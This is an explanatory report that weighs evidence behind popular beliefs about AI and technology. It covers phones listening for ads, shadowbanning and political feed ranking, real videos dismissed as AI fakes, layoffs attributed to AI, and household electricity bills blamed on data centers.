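Voice assistants do sometimes record people who haven't asked them to, but the evidence doesn't support the suspicion that companies routinely use such recordings to choose ads. Assistants such as Siri and Alexa have to process sound continuously to catch the phrase that activates them, and sometimes they mistake something else for it. *Covert Surveillance in Smart Devices* (2025), a review of earlier research, describes documented cases in which devices recorded private conversations without the intended trigger. In January 2025 Apple agreed to pay $95 million to settle a lawsuit over accidental recordings by Siri, but it denied wrongdoing and denied using Siri data for advertising.

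### Why the belief is convincing

An ad can match a recent conversation by coincidence, with little help from technology. Suppose someone sees 100 ads a day and talks about ten things that a company might advertise. If each of the 1,000 possible matches has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring by accident, an uncanny ad will appear about once every ten days, or 36 times a year. These numbers are invented, and real matches should be more common because advertisers target people's interests, which are also what people talk about. People also tend to forget the many ads that had nothing to do with their conversations.

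People also forget their own searches, and they may see ads based on somebody else's. An article in The New World, a British magazine, points out that people who live together often share an internet address. If a woman tells her husband about a pair of hiking boots and he looks them up that evening, she may see an ad for the boots the next morning. Because she never searched for them herself, the conversation seems to her like the only possible source.

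Segijn and colleagues' findings fit this account. In all three countries, people believed more strongly that they were being listened to if they had seen such ads more often, if the ads had appeared sooner after a conversation, and if they had heard more often about this happening to others. Skill with technology made no difference. A person can be very good at using a phone without knowing which companies receive data from it, and engineers outside those companies often can't find out either.

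*Mysterious and Manipulative Black Boxes* (2023), an analysis of people's written comments on recommendation systems, stresses how unequal this knowledge is. One commenter complained that it was "difficult for us but easy for them". The analysis concludes that past privacy scandals make it hard to tell such people that they are simply paranoid. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit partly blames technology companies, which spent more than two decades advertising themselves as all-knowing to sell more ads. Consumers heard these claims too and took them seriously.

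People who tend to believe in conspiracies are also more likely to believe that their phones are listening to them. Segijn and colleagues found a correlation between the two of 0.38 in the United States, 0.37 in the Netherlands and 0.28 in Poland, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring the American figure shows that differences in conspiracy-mindedness account statistically for about 14% of the variation in belief about listening. Many people distrust official explanations without thinking their phones are listening, or think so without being especially conspiratorial.

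Even 14% may be too high, because the questionnaire overlaps with the belief it is supposed to explain. One of its five statements is that organizations closely monitor all citizens. Someone who thinks her phone listens to her would agree with that, and so might a privacy lawyer who had read data brokers' contracts. The survey also can't show whether people believe their phones listen to them because they are already suspicious, or become suspicious after seeing several ads they can't explain.

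Someone can reasonably distrust a company with a microphone, given accidental recordings and a firm that boasted of deliberate ones. But that distrust doesn't show that the company recorded her conversation on Sunday and sold it to a shoe store. A matching ad is poor evidence too, because it would often have appeared anyway. The general claim that phones routinely do this is a misattribution. The claim about Sunday is harder to rule out but has little to support it.

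### Suppressed posts and political feeds

Beliefs about social media are harder to dismiss, because platforms do limit who sees a post. Users call it *shadowbanning* when a platform does this without telling the person who posted. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American nonprofit, reported in *Shedding Light on Shadowbanning* (2022) that nearly one in ten social media users in the United States believed it had happened to them. In a February 2024 Pew survey, 83% of Americans said it was very or somewhat likely that social media sites intentionally censor political viewpoints they find objectionable, up from 73% in 2020. The figure was 93% among Republicans and 74% among Democrats. Neither survey included a question about whether AI or an employee was responsible.

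Twitter long denied shadowbanning and blamed some of the restrictions that users noticed on bugs. Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan tested that explanation in *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning* (2021) by checking more than 2.5 million Twitter profiles for signs of limited visibility. Restricted accounts tended to cluster among users who interacted with one another, whereas bugs should have affected accounts more or less at random. The researchers therefore judged the bug explanation statistically unlikely.

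Later disclosures confirmed some users' suspicions that platforms were hiding their posts. In December 2022, journalists with access to Twitter's internal records published screenshots showing that the company had marked some accounts to be kept out of trending topics or search results. Three years earlier, TikTok had acknowledged limiting the reach of videos by people it considered vulnerable to bullying, including disabled users, and described the policy as a flawed attempt to protect them. In such cases people set the policy and software applied it, so a user who blamed "the algorithm" would have been right that the platform had hidden her posts but would have overlooked the employees who decided to hide them.

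Most posts that reach disappointingly few people are probably limited by ordinary ranking rules. Suppose a platform shows each new post to 50 of a user's 1,000 followers, and shows it to the other 950 only if at least five of the first group respond. If one post gets five responses and the next day's post gets four, her audience falls by 95%, from 1,000 to 50, and she reasonably looks for an equally large cause. She is right that an algorithm limited her reach, but nobody singled her out.

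Some evidence supports the belief that platforms steer feeds toward one political side. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár et al., 2022) used an experiment in which the company had kept nearly two million randomly chosen accounts on a feed without algorithmic ranking. In six of the seven countries studied, the ranking algorithm boosted posts from the mainstream right more than posts from the mainstream left. The researchers, several of whom worked at Twitter, couldn't explain why. An algorithm that promotes whatever gets a reaction will favor one side if that side's posts get more reactions, even if no one at the company wants this.

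A feed can also change opinions. In a 2023 experiment on X (formerly Twitter), Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned American users to a ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks. *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (2026) reports that people who switched to the ranked feed moved toward more conservative positions on several current issues, while people who switched away from it showed no comparable change. This is evidence that the ranking had a political effect, but showing that anyone intended it would take documents or testimony from inside the company.

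In January 2026, shortly after a new group of investors took control of TikTok's American business, users complained that videos criticizing the Trump administration were getting no views. TikTok blamed a power failure at a data center, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, announced a review. The users had some reason to suspect censorship, since the new investors included political allies of the president. A power failure would also have affected nonpolitical videos, so distinguishing between the two explanations would require comparing political videos with others posted at the same time. Users could see little beyond their own view counts.

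Platforms could settle many of these disputes by telling users what they had done. The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires them to give a user reasons when they restrict the visibility of a post because it is illegal or breaks their rules. But a user who gets no notice still has to trust that the platform would have sent one if it had restricted the post.

### Real events dismissed as AI fakes

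People can also give AI too much credit by believing that it made a real photograph or video. This mistake helps anyone the image embarrasses. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the *liar's dividend*. As the public learns that convincing fakes exist, a guilty person can more easily dismiss real evidence as fake.

Doubting a video can be rational. Suppose there are 1,000 rumors about politicians, 200 of them are true, and someone has filmed half of the true events. That makes 100 real videos. If forgers make fake videos for 1% of the 800 false rumors, there are also eight fakes, and a viewer who believes every video will be right 93% of the time. If forgery becomes easy and the rate rises to 20%, there are 160 fakes, and only 38% of the videos are real. Someone who falsely calls a real video fake benefits from these forgeries without having to make any.

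Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether this works in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024). They ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults in total. Participants learned about real scandals, mostly embarrassing things politicians had said, and then saw invented responses. In some, the politician called the story misinformation and stressed how hard it has become to know what is true. In others, the politician accused opponents of spreading lies, to rally supporters. Comparison groups saw no response or another kind, such as an apology.

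Both kinds of false denial raised support for the politician, including among people from the other party, and worked better than apologizing or staying silent. They worked against written reports of a scandal but were largely ineffective when participants saw video of it. The denials didn't reduce people's general trust in the media. The results gave some support to both expected explanations for the effect, doubt and partisan loyalty.

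The result for video may not last. All five experiments took place before programs that generate realistic video became widely available, so participants had less reason to doubt what they saw. In August 2025, Americans were asked about AI-generated images that appeared to show Donald Trump and the convicted sex offender Jeffrey Epstein with underage girls. According to beSpacific's *Nearly Half of Americans in 2025 Believed False Claims*, 35% believed the images were authentic, 38% were unsure, and only about a quarter recognized them as fake. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026*, only 20% of adults said it was easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate. People who are this unsure about fakes may also find it hard to reject a false claim that something real is fake.

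In September 2025, a reporter asked Trump about a video of someone throwing objects out of an upper window of the White House. Trump said the video was probably made with AI, although his press office had already indicated that it was real and said a contractor was doing maintenance. Trump then added that if something really bad happened, he might just have to blame AI.

This video mattered little, and reporters could point to the press office's earlier statement. A bystander who films a police shooting or a bribe has no press office to vouch for the footage. If the person in the video calls it a fake, viewers may have to wait for a forensic analysis, and many will make up their minds before it arrives.

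## Layoffs blamed on AI

In the first half of 2026, American employers named AI as the reason for 23% of the job cuts they announced. In a Gallup survey early that year, 1% of laid-off workers said AI was the main reason they had lost their jobs. None of the more than 160 companies that notified New York State of mass layoffs between March 2025 and May 2026 reported that automation had contributed. The three figures measure different things, and the people who supplied them had different reasons to mention AI or leave it out.

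### What employers announce

The 23% comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that companies hire to help laid-off employees find new jobs. Every month it adds up announced job cuts and sorts them by the reason employers gave, without checking whether the reason is true. Its *June 2026 Challenger Report* (2026) lists 443,604 cuts from January through June. Employers cited AI for 101,743 of them, more than for market and economic conditions (82,115) or closings (78,570).

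The cuts listed under each reason add up exactly to the total, so each cut appears under only one reason. Layoffs often have several causes. In November, Procter & Gamble gave AI as one of its reasons for a plan to eliminate 20% to 30% of its product supply jobs by 2030, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). The insurer Allstate also cited AI as a factor in its cuts. If new software and weak sales were both necessary for a layoff, as they were for half of the 100 insurance clerks in the earlier example, a table with one reason per job omits one of the causes.

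Employers also choose whether to call a new computer system AI. Challenger has a separate category for technological updates and automation, which accounts for only 1,353 cuts in the half-year. A company that replaced clerks with claims software could plausibly use either label, but employers named AI 75 times as often, probably in part because it is the more fashionable term.

Employers named AI for 21% of the cuts they announced from January through November, but the monthly share varied widely. It rose from 7% in January to 40% in May, fell to 3% in October and rose to 28% in November. AI's real effect on employment can't have changed that much in a few weeks, but a few large announcements can greatly change a monthly total. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, counts 16,807 cuts in November at makers of consumer products and 15,790 in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters.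 One company's plan probably makes up much of both numbers. Some of the workers it covers won't leave until 2030, and others may retire first.

The share also depends on how many jobs employers cut for other reasons. Mass layoffs by the federal government helped push total job cuts in the first half of 2025 to 744,308. If employers had blamed AI for the same number of cuts in that period, 101,743, its share would have been 14% instead of 23%.

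### Reasons to name AI

*AI washing* of layoffs means naming AI as the reason for job cuts that had other causes. Critics most often say companies do this to impress investors, but blaming AI can also make an unpopular decision look unavoidable. Jose and Chen (2026) report in *Australian Companies Face 'AI Washing' Claims After Wave of Job Cuts, Offshoring* that, according to unions and experts, large Australian companies increasingly cite AI as they cut jobs and move work abroad. If a worker whose job went to a cheaper country thinks software took it, she may decide that nobody could have prevented the loss instead of blaming her employer.

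AI washing is hard to prove, since a layoff "because of AI" can mean several things. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said of the April figures that the money for the roles was going to AI whether or not AI was replacing the jobs themselves (CME Group, 2026). An insurer that cuts clerks to pay for unrelated AI projects can truthfully cite AI as the reason, but someone who reads "300 jobs lost to AI" will probably picture software processing the claims.

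### New York's empty checkbox

Companies have less reason to name AI when writing to the government. New York's Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires large employers to notify the state before a mass layoff. In March 2025 the state's labor department added a box to the form for employers to tick if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, with a follow-up question about which technology. The National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) reports that none of the more than 160 companies that had filed notices by May 2026 attributed layoffs to AI or automation. They gave reasons such as economic conditions, bankruptcy and the end of a contract.

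If every company had answered candidly, the empty boxes would be strong evidence that automation rarely contributed to layoffs. If it had contributed at 23% of companies, the chance of finding none among 160 picked at random would be practically zero (0.77^160). The chance would be about 4% if the true rate were 2%, and about 20% if it were 1%. Candid answers would therefore suggest a true rate of no more than about 2%.

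But the box covers every kind of automation, including warehouse robots and self-service checkouts. It would be surprising if, in over a year, none of 160 companies had cut any jobs partly because of automation, so some of them probably left the box empty when it applied.

They could have done so without quite lying. The legislature never wrote the question into the WARN Act, so employers may consider it optional. They may also be unsure what counts as automation, or whether the box applies when automation was only one reason among several. Ticking it creates an official record for unions and reporters to find, and the company gets nothing in return. A bill in the state legislature would make candor more expensive still, by giving workers displaced by automation 90 days of continued work, equivalent pay or retraining. (Members of Congress have proposed disclosure rules of their own.)

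A company can cite AI to investors as a reason for layoffs and leave the box empty on its New York filing without contradicting itself, because the filing may cover different jobs. Finding a contradiction would require matching each filing with what the company announced about the same jobs.

### What laid-off workers know

In the first quarter of 2026, Gallup asked people who were out of work because of a layoff to give the main reason in their own words, and 1% mentioned AI or automation (James and Pendell, *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing*).

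Laid-off workers have no investors to impress, but they know less than their employers do about why their jobs were cut. Many cited restructuring, cost-cutting or the elimination of their role. James and Pendell caution that AI may have influenced those decisions without anyone telling the workers. A clerk who hears that her department is "restructuring" can't tell whether her managers had just watched a demonstration of AI claims software. Gallup also asked for the main reason, so a worker who saw AI as one cause among several would probably have named something else.

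Timing explains part of the gap between Gallup's 1% and Challenger's 23%. Most of the people Gallup surveyed had lost their jobs during 2025, when employers attributed far fewer cuts to AI. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) puts that year's figure at 54,836, or 4.5% of the 1.2 million cuts that employers announced. Gallup's survey also left out anyone who had already found another job.

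Gallup also found that laid-off workers used AI less than people who still had jobs, a pattern few workers would give as a reason for their own layoff. Among laid-off workers, 62% used AI once a year or less, compared with 50% of those still employed. In the technology industry, workers who used AI less than monthly were three times as likely to have been laid off as those who used it more. Managers may be keeping the employees who use AI, in which case AI affects who is laid off even where it doesn't affect the number of layoffs. Or the jobs they cut may have been ones in which AI was little help.

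### AI's share of all layoffs

Most layoffs never appear in a public announcement. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, the federal agency that measures employment, estimates the total from a monthly survey of about 21,000 workplaces. The monthly figures in its *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026) and the releases for January and June add up to about 10.4 million layoffs and discharges in the first half of 2026.

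| Period and measure | Total | Employers named AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June, announced cuts | 443,604 | 101,743 | 23% |
| January–June, all layoffs | about 10.4 million | 101,743 | about 1% |
| May, announced cuts | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| May, all layoffs | about 1.8 million | 38,579 | about 2% |

Employers therefore cited AI as the reason for about 1% of all layoffs in the half-year, and about 2% in May, the peak month. The percentages differ so much because announced cuts are only about 4% of all layoffs.

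The 1% figure is too high if employers exaggerated AI's part or haven't yet made the cuts they announced, and too low if many employers let people go because of AI without announcing it. In May, half of all private-sector layoffs took place at workplaces with fewer than 50 employees, and a small business that dismisses two people usually doesn't announce it. The official total of 10.4 million is also broad, since it includes people fired for misconduct and seasonal workers whose jobs ended. If those groups made up half the total, the AI cuts would be 2% of the rest.

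A small share of the national total can still be a large share of one industry, so a stable total can hide a bad year for programmers or journalists. The information sector, which includes software, publishing, film and telecommunications, laid off 51,000 people in May 2026, up from 34,000 a year earlier, while layoffs across the economy rose by only 2%. In October, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the sector's layoffs rose by 25,000 in a single month, although the national total was 324,000 lower than in October 2025. These figures don't show what caused the layoffs.

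### Fears compared with outcomes

All three accounts depend on what people were willing to say. Economists can avoid this problem by checking whether people in jobs that AI can do have fared worse than other workers. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) does this and compares the results with what workers expect.

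About 25,100 American workers were surveyed in six rounds between December 2024 and March 2026. On average, they saw a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years, though people who didn't use AI at work were asked about this only in the last round. Among non-users, 53% put the chance below 5%, while one in ten users put it above 50%. Unfamiliarity with AI evidently doesn't explain the fear, since users gave an average of 25%, compared with 18% for non-users, and an extra ten hours of use per week was associated with a further 3.2 percentage points.

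The researchers measured what had actually happened using a method called *difference-in-differences*. Suppose that before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, 1.0% of translators and 1.5% of roofers became unemployed in a typical month, and afterwards the figures were 1.4% and 1.7%. The risk rose by 0.4 points for translators and 0.2 for roofers. AI can't do much roofing, so the roofers' increase presumably reflects the wider economy. Subtracting it leaves 0.2 points as the estimated effect of AI on translators. The method assumes that, without AI, the risk would have changed by the same amount in both occupations. If demand for translators was already falling for some other reason, the estimate would wrongly include the resulting unemployment.

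Hartley and colleagues compared 85 groups of occupations by how much of the work a language model could help people do in half the time. Where they predicted that 10 percentage points more workers would use AI, job postings fell by an extra 2.7% and the share of workers becoming unemployed each month rose by an extra 0.14 percentage points, but neither difference was statistically significant.

That result is compatible with a sizable effect. About 1.1% of workers become unemployed in a typical month, and the study can't rule out an increase of 0.37 percentage points, or a third. For two occupations 20 points apart in AI use, it can't rule out an increase twice as large. For the most exposed jobs, these margins are too wide to support Hartley and colleagues' claim that they can exclude anything close to the displacement people fear.

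They did find an effect when they used a different measure of exposure, which the AI company Anthropic built largely from records of how people use AI. Postings fell by 11% for every 10 points of predicted use, and chance is unlikely to explain the result. The researchers distrust this finding because companies already under pressure to cut labor costs may be the quickest to adopt AI, so some of the postings would have disappeared anyway. That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the true effect is zero.

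The data also end too early to cover the most recent layoff announcements. The job postings data end in February 2025 and the unemployment data in late 2025, but employers attributed nearly twice as many job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026 as in all of 2025.

Even with newer data, the study wouldn't test whether people are wrong about past layoffs, because it compares fears with outcomes. A worker who said in March 2026 that she had a 20% chance of losing her job to AI within two years was making a forecast about the period up to March 2028. Hartley and colleagues acknowledge that workers may be correctly predicting losses that haven't happened yet.

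### Young workers and jobs that never opened

AI can reduce employment without any layoffs if companies stop hiring. The best-known evidence of harm comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), in which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen studied records from ADP, which runs payrolls for millions of American workers. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations since late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations did not fall similarly.

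Technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, and interest rates rose sharply in 2022, so some of these jobs would have disappeared anyway. But the decline remained when Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out technology companies and when they allowed for bad years at particular employers. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025) found a similar pattern in résumé and job posting data. After adopting AI, companies employed fewer junior staff than other companies, mainly because they hired fewer people rather than dismissing more.

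Research from 2026 has mostly not found a general rise in layoffs. Hyman and colleagues looked for one in California's unemployment insurance claims, and Audoly, Guerin and Topa looked for a fall in job postings. Hartley and colleagues cite both studies as agreeing with their own results. Massenkoff and McCrory, who developed Anthropic's exposure measure, found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers. They did see tentative signs that companies had slowed hiring of young people into exposed occupations.

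These findings are compatible. A company that used to hire ten junior programmers a year and now hires five hasn't laid anyone off. If it advertises five senior positions instead, its total number of postings doesn't change either.

If a 23-year-old sends out 80 applications and hears nothing back, no employer tells her whether AI was a reason. Challenger's count and New York's layoff notices leave her out because no employer has cut her job, and Gallup put its question only to people who had been through a layoff. She may well blame the economy or her own résumé. If she does, and AI is the reason there were so few openings, she is making the kind of mistake the blind-spot view predicts.

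### Which way the error runs

AI almost certainly doesn't cause nearly a quarter of layoffs, though someone who hears that it is behind 23% of job cuts could easily conclude that it does. A quarter of all layoffs in the first half of 2026 would be about 2.6 million. For AI to have caused that many, employers would have to have kept quiet about, or blamed on something else, about 25 AI-related cuts for every one they attributed to AI. Employers do sometimes hide AI's role, as New York's forms suggest, but probably not on that scale.

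Layoffs on that scale should also have been visible in the national figures, but the monthly layoff rate stayed between 1.0% and 1.2% of all jobs. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor data firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that the data did not show AI replacing workers in large numbers. For AI layoffs to have risen that much without raising the overall rate, layoffs for other reasons would have had to fall by more than two million in six months, and nothing else in the economy suggests that they did.

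The true share is much harder to estimate. One percent is a reasonable guess, but the evidence would also fit 0.5% or 3%. The claim that AI has caused no job losses is also weak, particularly for the technology industry. And people may more often overlook AI's effect on young people looking for their first job than exaggerate it.

Nobody knows how many people overestimate AI's part in past layoffs, because the polls that find widespread worry about AI and jobs mostly ask about the future. A pollster could instead ask, "Out of every 100 people laid off in the United States last year, how many lost their jobs because of AI?" Someone who answered 25 would be overestimating AI's part, while 2 would be a defensible answer.

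## Electricity bills blamed on data centers

Unlike most polls about AI and jobs, several recent polls about electricity measure what people think has already raised their bills. In March 2026, Pew found that three-quarters of American adults thought their home energy costs had gone up over the last few years. *Many Americans hold utility companies responsible for their rising home energy bills* (Kennedy and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that 43% of them called data centers a major reason and another 23% a minor one. More of them, 64%, said a major reason was that utility companies wanted to make more money. Through 2024, data centers probably did little to raise household rates in most of the country. Since 2025 they have put clearer pressure on prices in the mid-Atlantic states, and forecasts for some other regions are worse.

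### Whom people blame

In August 2025, 28% of people blamed the construction of new data centers "a lot" for rising electricity prices, which put it near the bottom of a list of about a dozen causes. By May 2026 more than half did, and it topped the list, according to Heatmap's *Americans Now Blame Data Centers for Their Rising Power Bills*. The share roughly doubled in both parties, to 62% among Democrats and 40% to 45% among Republicans. In May it was 67% among people under 35 and 44% among those over 65.

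Data centers can't have doubled their electricity use in those nine months, since the last doubling took most of five years. But residential electricity rates did rise by 7.3% between April 2025 and April 2026, according to a federal analysis cited by Consumer Reports. People with higher bills may have looked for a cause and found one already in the news. An availability cascade could produce a jump like this, but so could people learning about a real change, and the polls don't show which happened.

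How many people blame data centers depends heavily on the question. In Morning Consult's tracking poll, reported in Tampa Free Press' *Lights Out?*, 69% of voters blamed AI data centers for rising electricity prices. In a March poll for The Center Square, a news service, voters apparently had to pick one answer. Only 15% blamed AI data centers, another 22% said companies were using them as an excuse to raise profits, and 27% picked general inflation. When the advocacy group Climate Power asked people in June about utility bills and gas prices together, they put most of the blame on the cost of oil and gas and the war with Iran (Climate Power's *GSG Data Center Survey Memo* (2026)).

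The 22% who suspected an excuse were describing something like AI washing, but by a utility instead of an employer. But utilities' greed and data centers' demand for power overlap as explanations, because regulators let a private utility earn a return on what it builds. A data center that needs a new power line therefore also gives the utility a way to make more money. Someone who told Pew that both were major reasons may have been thinking of the same power line.

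Pew's question also covered more than electricity. Residential natural gas prices rose by 26% from 2021 to 2025, about as much as electricity prices (27%), so some people who heat with gas were probably thinking of their gas bill. Data centers have little to do with the rise in gas prices, because the power plants that serve them burned only about 2% of the gas used in the United States in 2024.

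It is also unclear whether people oppose data centers because of their electricity bills. Heatmap describes rising prices as a big part of the reason, but a Harvard/MIT poll described in Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026) found that people worried more about how the projects might change their communities.

### How a new customer changes everyone's rates

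A utility has to pay for power plants, lines and poles however much electricity it sells, and it recovers these fixed costs from its customers. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year, so it needs to charge 10 cents per kWh to cover them. (The example leaves out fuel for existing customers to keep the arithmetic simple.) Then data centers open and buy another 2 billion kWh a year.

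| What happens | Yearly cost | Sales | Average price per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| No data centers | $1.0 billion | 10 TWh | 10.0 cents |
| Serving them adds $100 million | $1.1 billion | 12 TWh | 9.2 cents |
| Serving them adds $400 million | $1.4 billion | 12 TWh | 11.7 cents |
| The utility spends $100 million a year, but they never open | $1.1 billion | 10 TWh | 11.0 cents |

The price falls if the utility has plants and lines to spare, and rises if it has to build expensive new ones. It stays the same if serving the data centers costs $200 million, or 10 cents for each new kWh. Below that, they cost less to serve per kWh than the average existing customer, so the average price falls.

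But a household doesn't necessarily pay the average. Suppose serving the data centers adds only $100 million in costs, but the utility attracts them with a price of 4 cents per kWh. They pay $80 million, existing customers have to cover the other $20 million, and the price for those customers rises to 10.2 cents even though the overall average has fallen. At 6 cents per kWh, the data centers pay $120 million, and the price for existing customers falls to 9.8 cents. A large discount can still leave households better off, provided that the data centers pay more than it costs to serve them.

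People disagree about whether data centers raise other customers' electricity bills. Harvard ELI's *Extracting Profits from the Public* (2025) argues that utilities always assure regulators that deals with technology companies won't raise other customers' bills, and that verifying this is nearly impossible because a utility's costs are hard to assign to one customer. Beer, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates*, reviewed 11 studies and found no evidence that other customers had subsidized data centers in the past. They work for the consulting firm E3, and the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, paid for their paper and reviewed it before publication. If costs are as hard to trace as Harvard ELI argues, the lack of evidence for subsidies is only weak evidence that there were none.

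Data centers can also raise other customers' bills without any unfair deal. In much of the country, utilities buy power in a wholesale market, where the most expensive plant needed at a given moment sets the price for all the power sold. If serving the data centers requires a plant that charges 6 cents per kWh when the previous price was 5, existing customers pay an extra cent on each of their 10 billion kWh. That costs them $100 million a year, even if the data centers pay for every wire they use.

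### Household rates through 2024

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which the US Department of Energy funds, collects public data on electricity prices and their possible causes in *Retail Electricity Price Trends and Drivers* (2026). Utility Dive reports from the 2026 update that residential rates had risen 33% since 2019, mostly because of inflation. After adjusting for inflation, the national average price for all customers was only 3% higher than in 2019, and nearly all of that increase came in 2025, when the price rose 2.6%. From 2019 to 2024, electricity prices rose about as fast as prices in general, while data centers more than doubled their electricity use.

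Many people's electricity bills rose sharply before the AI boom could have affected them much. According to Heatmap, the average price rose 21% between November 2020 and November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The states with the largest increases also had other obvious reasons for them. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Guevara, 2026), a Columbia University review supported by Google's charitable arm, puts the cost of wildfires in California at roughly 4 cents per kWh. In Maine, the average customer of one utility is paying about $20 a month for recovery from the 2024 winter storms. In Virginia, where data centers use more than a fifth of all electricity, rates rose about as much as in the average state.

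Comparing states this way can mislead, because companies may build data centers where they expect electricity to stay cheap. Data centers could then raise prices in those states and still appear harmless. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) tried to avoid this problem in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* Two of the three work at EPRI, a research institute funded largely by electric utilities, which stand to gain from large new customers.

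The researchers needed a factor that affected where companies built data centers but had no other connection to electricity prices. They chose each state's mileage in the 1947 plan for the interstate highways. Fiber-optic cables tend to follow highways, and data centers need fast connections, so states with more planned miles later attracted more data centers. The 1947 planners could not have considered electricity rates in 2024. The researchers could therefore compare states with more and fewer planned miles, allowing for differences in region, population and economic output. Economists call a factor used this way an *instrumental variable*.

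Watten and colleagues estimate that between 2015 and 2024, a doubling of data center capacity lowered residential rates by 3.5%, with a margin of error from 1.4% to 12.1%. (The formula uses logarithms, and an exact calculation gives 2.4%.) They conclude that data center growth from 2019 to 2024 cut the average household's rates by about 6%. But when they used data from those years alone, the effect was half as large, which would make the cut about 3%. Simpler comparisons within states or regions showed almost no effect.

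The method assumes that highways are linked to electricity prices only through data centers, which is doubtful. For example, the study puts Pennsylvania and New Jersey in the same region. Pennsylvania had many more highway miles in the plan, but it also has far more natural gas. If gas makes Pennsylvania's electricity cheaper, the study would wrongly attribute some of the price difference to data centers. The link between highways and data centers is also fairly weak in the main estimate, though the researchers used a margin of error designed for that problem.

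A bigger limitation is that the study mainly compares states. USAFacts' *Are AI data centers driving up your electric bill?* points out that electricity markets often cover several states, so a data center can raise prices outside its own state. If data centers in Virginia raised prices equally in Virginia and Maryland, comparing the two states would show no effect. Watten and colleagues looked for such spillovers, but the highway method worked very badly in that test.

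The evidence is strong enough to reject data centers as a main cause of higher household rates nationwide before 2025. The evidence that they lowered rates is weaker, and an effect close to zero seems at least as likely. A Rutgers team studied more than 2,000 data centers and also found no significant effect on prices through 2024 (New Jersey State Policy Lab (2026)). They warned that an effect might still appear, since most of the centers in their sample were of the older, traditional kind.

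### Higher prices near data centers

Daniel Yue of Georgia Tech and Yiyang Zeng used a difference-in-differences method to compare counties before and after their first data center opened with counties that had none. Where they could measure the effect cleanly, electricity prices rose by about 5% after a data center arrived, according to Georgia Tech's *Data Centers Are Booming. Who Benefits?*.

Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, object that companies pick counties where they expect growth, and growth might raise electricity prices by itself. They used a different method, based partly on how close a county was to older long-distance fiber lines, and still found that data centers raised local electricity prices between 1995 and 2020. They measured the average price for all customers. Large users usually pay less per kWh than households,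 so adding a data center should lower that average, which makes the increase they found more convincing.

Data centers can raise prices in a county without raising them across the state if the local utility has to build new lines and substations and charges its own customers for them, while the rest of the state benefits from spreading the cost of existing plants over more sales. The studies also cover different years and measure data center growth differently, so they may not contradict each other. A resident of a county with a new data center has more reason to blame it than the state averages suggest, although 5% would still be a small part of a 33% increase.

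### The mid-Atlantic since 2025

The best evidence that data centers have raised costs comes from PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, including Virginia, Maryland and Pennsylvania. PJM holds auctions to pay power plants for promising to be available when demand is highest. The price rose by a record amount between the auctions for 2024–25 and 2025–26. Beer and colleagues attribute about half of the increase to growth in demand, mainly from data centers, and the other half to changes such as new market rules and power plant retirements. The data center industry paid for their work, so they had little reason to exaggerate data centers' share of the increase.

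Data centers can account for half of the rise in the auction price but a smaller share of the rise in a household's bill, because other costs also raise the bill. Suppose a family's monthly bill goes up by $15, and $10 of that comes from the auction. Data centers would then be responsible for about $5, or a third of the increase. The effects of data centers and plant closures can also depend on each other. A region with plenty of power plants can lose one or gain a data center without much effect on the price, but the price may jump when both happen. Each cause could then account for more than its half, as with the insurance clerks who lost their jobs only because weak sales and new software coincided.

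In *Processing Power*, Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, estimated the effect of data centers on wholesale electricity prices. They built a model that chooses the cheapest available plants to meet demand in each hour from 2021 to late 2025, and ran it with and without data centers. Data centers raised wholesale prices by 2% to 6% on average nationwide and by more than 10% in the region that includes most of Virginia and the Carolinas. In Texas, which has the second-largest concentration of data centers, the effect was very small, probably because companies there have built so many new power plants.

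Wholesale energy makes up about half of what customers pay, so a 2% to 6% increase in wholesale prices would add roughly 1% to 3% to retail rates. Residential rates rose by 27% between 2021 and 2025, and data centers would explain at most about 4 of those 27 points. This estimate leaves out PJM's auction and the cost of new power lines, so the true figure could be higher. It also leaves out the benefit of spreading fixed costs over more sales, and the model doesn't account for power plants that companies built because they expected data centers to need them.

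### Where the belief fits the evidence

Public blame for data centers is similar across regions, even though their effect on electricity prices varies a great deal. In Heatmap's May poll, new data centers were the most-blamed cause everywhere except the West, where they came one point behind the oil and gas industry. Yet Kay and colleagues found that data centers added less than a tenth of a cent per kWh to wholesale prices in most of California, compared with about half a cent around Virginia. The effect in the Pacific Northwest was closer to Virginia's. People seem to base their explanation more on national news than on conditions at their own utility.

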